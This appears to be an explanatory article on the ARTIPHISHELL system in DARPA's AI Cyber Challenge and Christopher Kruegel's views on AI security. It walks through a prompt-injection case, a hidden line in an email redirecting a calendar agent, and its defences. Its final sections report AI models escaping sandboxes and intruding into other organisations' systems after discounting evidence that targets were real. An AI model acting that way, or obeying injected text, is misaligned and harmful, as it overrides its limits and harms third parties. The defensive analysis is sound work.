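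Once it has a proof, ARTIPHISHELL looks for the root cause, which may be far from the line where the program crashed. A language-model agent investigates, and a separate component without a language model ranks possible causes using crash reports, static analysis and patterns seen during fuzzing. Two kinds of patcher then propose repairs. One, an agent, explores the code freely and revises its work. The other uses conventional program analysis to find the relevant code and prompts a language model for a small fix in a single step.

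ARTIPHISHELL keeps the proposals from both and tests them. The patched program must still build and pass its own tests, and up to 20 inputs known to crash the original must no longer crash it. A language model reviews the patch, and fuzzers attack the patched program for five minutes in case the fix is incomplete. ARTIPHISHELL holds the patches that pass until the hour is up. It never submitted a patch for a flaw it could not first trigger. *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison by the rival team Trail of Bits, classed this policy as conservative.

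Zhang and colleagues counted 53 components in the system, which had the broadest coverage of techniques in the final. UCSB said it had more than sixty AI agents. The counts probably use different units, and several of the components contain no language model.

Zhang and colleagues list only the winner, Team Atlanta, as combining fuzzing with symbolic execution in the final. Shellphish members had earlier built Driller to combine the two, but the team now used language models to get past the conditions that stopped a fuzzer.

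### The result

ARTIPHISHELL came fifth of seven. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, scored nearly three times as many points.

| Points from | ARTIPHISHELL | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of vulnerability | 47.8 | 79.6 |
| Patches | 54.3 | 171.0 |
| Judging alerts | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Bundles | 25.3 | 136.2 |
| Total | 135.9 | 392.8 |

Patches and bundles account for almost nine-tenths of the gap. ARTIPHISHELL found flaws reasonably well but failed to repair most of them. It submitted 31 distinct proofs, 28 of them correct, but only 11 patches. Since most bundles linked a proof to its patch, having few patches also meant having few bundles.

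ARTIPHISHELL lost only 0.1 points for errors, the smallest deduction of any team, and all 11 of its patches and all seven of its bundles were correct. Theori finished third but would have finished second without the 16.3 points it lost for errors.

The perfect patch record is limited evidence of reliability, because a system whose patches are right 80% of the time would still get 11 in a row right about 9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think the figure probably reflects strict filtering and the particular flaws that ARTIPHISHELL patched, rather than a solution to the problem of patches that pass every test but are wrong. Such patches were common in their own experiments, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 53 patches that passed the automatic checks and two experts judged 20 of them wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing the mistake, while others changed what the program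 did in ways its tests did not cover.

ARTIPHISHELL judged 9 of the 13 static-analysis alerts correctly. Eight of the alerts were genuine, so calling every alert genuine would have been correct 8 times.

### Reliability

Zhang and colleagues compare ARTIPHISHELL with Atlantis because both came from large research teams that tried many techniques at once. Atlantis ran reliably in all seven phases of the final, whereas "reliability issues" kept many of ARTIPHISHELL's techniques from earning points. An earlier version of their paper also called ARTIPHISHELL over-engineered, but the later version drops the word. That criticism is harder to support than the one about reliability, since the winning system was also broad and complicated.

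Shellphish published a post-mortem in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the team described several system faults, including a wrong setting for its language-model budget. ARTIPHISHELL spent $54,900 on computing but only $2,900 of the $50,000 available for models, while Atlantis spent $29,400 on models. The wrong setting may explain some of the missing patches, but it is unknown how many points the team lost because of it. Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but a system that keeps running also has more chances to spend.

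Other teams had similar trouble. Compiling one Wireshark task took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to two systems stalling after they had been doing well. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code, and even Atlantis silently failed on every task from one Java project.

Zhang and colleagues also ran standard techniques on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions. Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java), and Claude Code could patch 33. They concluded that a system applying such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The laboratory tests were easier than the competition, however, because the fuzzers ran only on parts of the software known to contain a flaw, and the patching agents received the organisers' own crashing inputs.

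Language models helped six of the seven systems each find between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, mostly where a recent code change hinted at the location or the input needed a complicated format. Every system failed on two flaws in curl because they required several cryptographic or encoding steps in a row, and small errors by the models added up. A flaw can be hard to trigger even when an expert can easily see it in the code. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reviewed the planted curl flaws in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) and found them all "rather straight forward".

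Several of the study's authors came from Shellphish's rivals Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta directed the study, and the team helped to fund it. The remaining authors included the competition's organisers. The authors had good access to the evidence, including every team's code and the official database, and Gibbs and Shoshitaishvili gave feedback and shared an internal Shellphish document. The explanation of why ARTIPHISHELL fell short and the flattering comparison with Atlantis depend on the authors' judgement, but the scores do not.

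### After the final

The finalists' systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 across ten projects; every team found at least one, and 12 were patched. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave a figure of 18 when the results came out. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the security firm Ada Logics later reproduced and confirmed 27 issues from the competition before reporting them to the projects.

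The ACTION AI Institute, which Vigna directs, wrote that the finalists could find and patch a vulnerability for about $152 on average. But in DARPA's slides, that figure is the cost of any one successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, an alert judgement or a bundle. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 and patched 43 of the flaws DARPA counted as known, or roughly $8,300 per patched flaw. ARTIPHISHELL spent $57,800 and produced 11 patches, or over $5,000 per patch.

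All seven teams have released their systems through the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*. DARPA and ARPA-H offered each team another $200,000 to build its system into critical software, according to Trail of Bits (2025). Adoption may be slow, because the systems ran on large rented clusters with hundreds of dollars to spend on each task, and few volunteer maintainers can afford that.

Gibbs and several teammates, including Lukas Dresel, founded a company, also called Artiphishell, which has raised about $1.5 million. It takes the warnings a customer's existing tools produce, tries to trigger each one, and writes a patch when it succeeds. It does not look for new flaws. There is plenty of demand for this kind of sorting. Stenberg mentions an AI tool that reported more than 600 potential issues in curl alone. Gibbs says that in one test on 1,000 warnings, the company's system reproduced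 about 50 real vulnerabilities. Some of the other 950 may also have been real, since a system can fail to trigger a flaw that an attacker could.

Language models have also improved much since the final. In their laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues ran one of Team Atlanta's patching agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. By early 2026 they called the performance of newer models at finding and repairing flaws "striking", citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Team Atlanta's tests of coding agents. They expect better models to allow simpler systems, so some of ARTIPHISHELL's 53 components may no longer be necessary. They still see a use for conventional tools alongside the models, because models can report flaws that don't exist and give different answers on different runs. A stronger model also would not by itself have corrected the budget setting or freed up disk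 space. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models could help with this kind of engineering too, but no team in the final had tried it.

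## Public statements: AI in attack and defence

ARTIPHISHELL's code is public and DARPA scored its results, so outsiders can check most of what Shellphish achieved. Kruegel's opinions about AI are harder to establish because the public record of them consists only of a talk, a webinar and short remarks in a few university articles. Most of these exist partly to promote the work they describe.

| Date | Occasion | Subject |
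|---|---|---|
| 2023 or 2024 | Article on the ACTION Institute | Making AI agents ethical and trustworthy |
| 2024 | Public talk at UCSB | "AI for Security, Security for AI" |
| Around late 2024 | University of California research report | A foundation model of binary code |
| June 2025 | Article on ARTIPHISHELL | What the team had achieved |
| By June 2026 | Webinar for IT managers | Securing AI agents |

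None of these statements concerns AI takeover, regulation or a pause in AI development, and Kruegel's web page states no position on AI. Neither his silence nor Vigna's opinions show what he thinks about those subjects. Vigna has his own public record on AI, including the event described in the ACTION Institute's *Giovanni Vigna Featured in National Academies' Report Release Webinar*.

### Using AI for defence

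Kruegel gave his 2024 talk in a UCSB series that began as part of a summer programme for high-school students and later opened to the public. According to the ACTION Institute, each talk in the series lasts 28 minutes, followed by half an hour of questions. The title of Kruegel's talk refers to both using AI to protect computer systems and protecting AI systems from attack.

Kruegel described a specific plan for using AI in defence in Colwell's *Defending Against a Digital Threat*. The article covers a project that David Wagner of UC Berkeley led with Kruegel and Hao Chen of UC Davis. The team was training a foundation model on binary code, the compiled form in which programs run. "Think of it as a ChatGPT for code," Kruegel said. Foundation models are large general models that developers later adapt to narrower tasks, and the team could then fine-tune this one to detect malware, classify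 it or analyse threats.

Malware rarely comes with its source code, so a model that works directly on binaries would be useful. Wagner argued for the project by pointing out that conventional detectors look for known patterns, which malware authors evade with small changes. A model that had learned what code does, as well as what it looks like, might also recognise the altered version.

The article gives no detection rates. In it, UCNI, the University of California initiative that funded the project, credits the team's AI methods with finding dozens of serious vulnerabilities in open-source libraries, but finding mistakes in legitimate software is a different task from recognising malware. The article also acknowledges that early experiments with generative AI for code analysis "were not always encouraging". A model of binary code could learn little from a packed program before it was unpacked.

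There is better evidence for the general approach. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed research in which foundation models for binary code outperformed older neural networks and rule-based tools on several reverse-engineering tasks. They also cited work in which models trained on large amounts of unlabelled data performed better on unfamiliar malware. Poor performance on unfamiliar malware was the main weakness of the classifiers in the packing study.

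On 26 June 2025, the day Shellphish submitted ARTIPHISHELL to the final, Kruegel told UC Santa Barbara that he believed the team had "meaningfully advanced the state-of-the-art in software security". He said this before the judges had scored anything, in an article wishing the team luck, so it is better read as a supervisor's opinion of the research than as a report of results. ARTIPHISHELL's fifth place doesn't refute it, since a system can introduce good techniques and still run unreliably.

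### The ACTION Institute and trustworthy agents

The ACTION Institute is a research programme on AI agents for cybersecurity, led by UCSB and involving 11 universities. The US National Science Foundation funds it with a five-year, $20 million grant. Vigna is the director, and Kruegel is a co-principal investigator, one of the senior researchers responsible for the grant. AI Institutes lists him on projects to build agents that assess systems, detect attacks and work out who was behind them.

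Vigna argues that the institute is needed because attacks now come too fast and in too many forms for people to handle alone. Fernandez, writing for UCSB, gives the example of a city whose water and power systems run on shared software. An attacker slips a flaw into that software and spreads through the network in steps that each look like a glitch. The institute wants agents that can recognise such an attack, identify the attacker, respond and restore the systems.

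In UC Santa Barbara's *New ACTION Institute Teams Humans and AI to Fight Cyberattacks*, Kruegel discusses the risks of the AI agents themselves. "If you use AI wrong, you can hurt entire classes of people," he says, adding that this has already happened. He wants developers to be careful about what knowledge they encode in an agent, what it learns from data, and how they align it with "the highest ethical values".

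In AI safety, "alignment" often means getting a capable system to pursue the goals its developers intended. Harm to "entire classes of people" sounds more like discrimination. The remark is too short to show whether Kruegel also had loss of control in mind. His concern about what an agent learns from data also fits the TrojanPuzzle work, although the danger there was an attacker's choice of training files rather than a developer's carelessness about values.

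In the same article, Vigna says people should stay involved in decisions, "in an efficient, targeted way". This will be hard to arrange, because the institute's premise is that human defenders are too slow. Making an agent wait for approval before it disconnects a server gives the attacker more time, but an agent that acts without approval could shut down the water supply by mistake, even when there is no attack.

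João Hespanha, another co-principal investigator, told Fernandez that a defence against one kind of attack must not create a new vulnerability. A defensive agent could easily create one, because it needs powerful access to disconnect a server and has to detect attacks by reading logs, files and messages that the attacker may have written.

### Old principles for AI agents

Kruegel discussed the security of agents in a webinar for The Velocity Room, which holds online events for IT managers. The Velocity Room's *Shifting From AI Hype to 1970s Security Principles*, undated but online by 26 June 2026, consists of three short quotations from Kruegel followed by the host's advice. The host calls him Cisco's chief scientist, a post that his web page does not mention.

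The host's summary is that new AI threats are "just old-school vulnerabilities dressed up in natural language", which is a stronger claim than any in the quotations. Kruegel says that the old principles are still relevant, which is compatible with some of the threats being new.

Kruegel begins his argument by saying that mixing data with instructions "has caused havoc historically", and he gives SQL injection and buffer overflows as examples. A website is open to SQL injection if it looks up customers by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a database command. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then their own command, which the database runs. In a buffer overflow, input that is too long for the space set aside for it can overwrite the memory that determines which instruction the program runs next.

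Agents mix data and instructions by design. A language model receives the user's request and everything the agent has read as one stream of text, and any part of it can affect what the agent does next. As Kruegel puts it, "Input data is the code." An attacker who can add text to what the agent reads can therefore try to give it instructions, which is called prompt injection.

Kruegel then discusses sandboxes, which protect the other files and programs on an agent's machine. But an agent also holds passwords or access tokens for the outside services it uses, and the sandbox does not control what the agent does on those services. "What happens if it abuses those credentials?" he asks.

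For a solution he turns to three principles from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. Complete mediation means checking every access. Separation of privilege means requiring two independent approvals for a sensitive action, as some bank vaults need two keys. Kruegel calls these principles the foundation of "Zero Trust", the current practice of checking every request, even those from inside an organisation's own network.

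Suppose an agent reads an employee's email and books the meetings people ask for. It runs in a sandbox and has the employee's calendar password. A stranger sends an email with a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to invite an outside address to every meeting next month. If the agent obeys, the stranger receives the meetings' titles, guest lists and joining links. The sandbox does not stop this, because the agent has touched no forbidden file and has logged in to a service it is supposed to use.

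Under the 1975 principles, the agent would not have the password. A separate program would hold it and check each request before passing it on. The agent could see when the employee was free and create new events, but could not change existing ones. It would need the employee's approval to invite anyone outside the company. The host of The Velocity Room recommends a similar arrangement, in which a proxy keeps the credentials away from the model, and this directly answers Kruegel's question.

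With these limits, the hostile email can do much less harm, but the stranger could still fill the employee's afternoons with fake meetings, because booking meetings is the agent's job. Access controls restrict which actions an agent can take, but they can't check whether it has a good reason for taking a permitted one.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command with a blank in it. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the visitor's text, so the text can only fill the blank. If a visitor enters a name containing a quotation mark and a command, the database treats the whole entry as a name.

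Natural language has no equivalent of the blank. Developers can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This helps, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them, and an attacker can look for wording that makes it follow them. An agent that handles email also often has to do what an email asks, whereas a database never needs to treat a customer's name as a command. For example, "Could we meet on Tuesday?" is both data and a request that the user wants the agent to act on.

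Buffer overflows may be the better comparison. C programmers never eliminated them, so system designers added protections that made them harder to exploit, and attackers found ways around some of those protections. Agents may need the same kind of layered defence for a long time.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) nevertheless attempted a formal separation in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The other extracts information from untrusted text such as emails but cannot take any action. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against a security policy before every action.

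In the calendar example, the first model would write a program that fetches the emails, gets the proposed times and creates the events. The hidden line could not add a step to that program, because the first model never receives the email. The line could still cause the second model to return a false time.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss is modest for many uses, but the design is least suited to open-ended requests, such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the agent cannot plan its steps until it has read the untrusted text.

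Other practitioners give advice similar to Kruegel's. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge recommends least privilege, sandboxes where feasible, and human approval for irreversible actions, with filters on the model's behaviour as a useful but imperfect extra. Corbridge puts more emphasis than Kruegel on what is new about agents. They do not behave the same way every time, so an agent that ignores a hostile email in testing may obey the same email later. Agents that act on critical systems also have little of the layered defence that ordinary inboxes have built up over decades.

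The principles also fit some AI threats better than others. The poisoned model in TrojanPuzzle needs no access to anything, because it suggests an insecure line that a developer authorised to change the program then accepts.

### Whether AI favours attackers

In his public statements, Kruegel describes what AI can do for defenders but does not say whether attackers will gain more. Potter and colleagues asked AI and security experts that question in 2025. On average, the experts expected the balance to favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten.

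The direction of these figures is more informative than their exact values. Potter's team recruited respondents by emailing colleagues and asking them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished, and no question had more than 46 answers. The team also has institutional ties to Kruegel through Wenbo Guo, who works at UCSB, and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, who is an ACTION researcher.

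Their review of 183 papers and reports gives a reason for the expected gap. They found that AI is widely used in attacks, especially those that deceive people. In one case, criminals used a fake video of a company's chief financial officer to steal $25 million. Program analysis would not have prevented this, because the software had no flaw to find. On the defensive side, the researchers found AI helping to detect attacks and look for vulnerabilities, but no work on using it to deploy repairs. This matters for systems like ARTIPHISHELL because a patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and until then an attacker who discovers the same flaw can use it.

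The review stopped in August 2025, and models have since become much better at finding and repairing flaws. More recent warnings still suggest that attackers have the advantage in the short term. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they know the subject but also have a commercial interest in it.

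### Containment and alignment

By then several companies had disclosed that their models had escaped inadequate sandboxes and broken into other organisations' systems. Scientists responded in October with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which had 420 signatories. The signatories included David Evans of the University of Virginia, who worked on TrojanPuzzle, and dozens of Canadian academics, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026).

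The signatories accept two readings of the incidents: that the models were badly aligned and behaved unpredictably, and that the companies neglected standard security practice and could have prevented the harm with stronger sandboxes. They ask for more research on alignment as well as better containment. For now, they want developers to keep models with hacking skills disconnected from the internet by default. They also call for an international body to set standards for models that need more access, and for companies to report containment failures, which would eventually become public.

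Kruegel's webinar remarks fit the containment half of this programme, but disconnection would not suit the agents he described, which need a connection to read email or book meetings. For connected models, the letter recommends weighing what a model may do against how well anyone can predict that its actions will be safe. Least privilege is one way to apply that advice, and it is easiest when the job is narrow. A calendar agent needs only a few permissions, but an agent that tests a company's security must be able to break into computers, so the important limit is which computers it can reach.

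In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic attributed four intrusions by its own models to both a misconfiguration that left the tests connected to the internet and misaligned behaviour. The models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. Restricting network access would have blocked the intrusions even if the models had still discounted that evidence, but it would not have made them more careful in a job that requires internet access.
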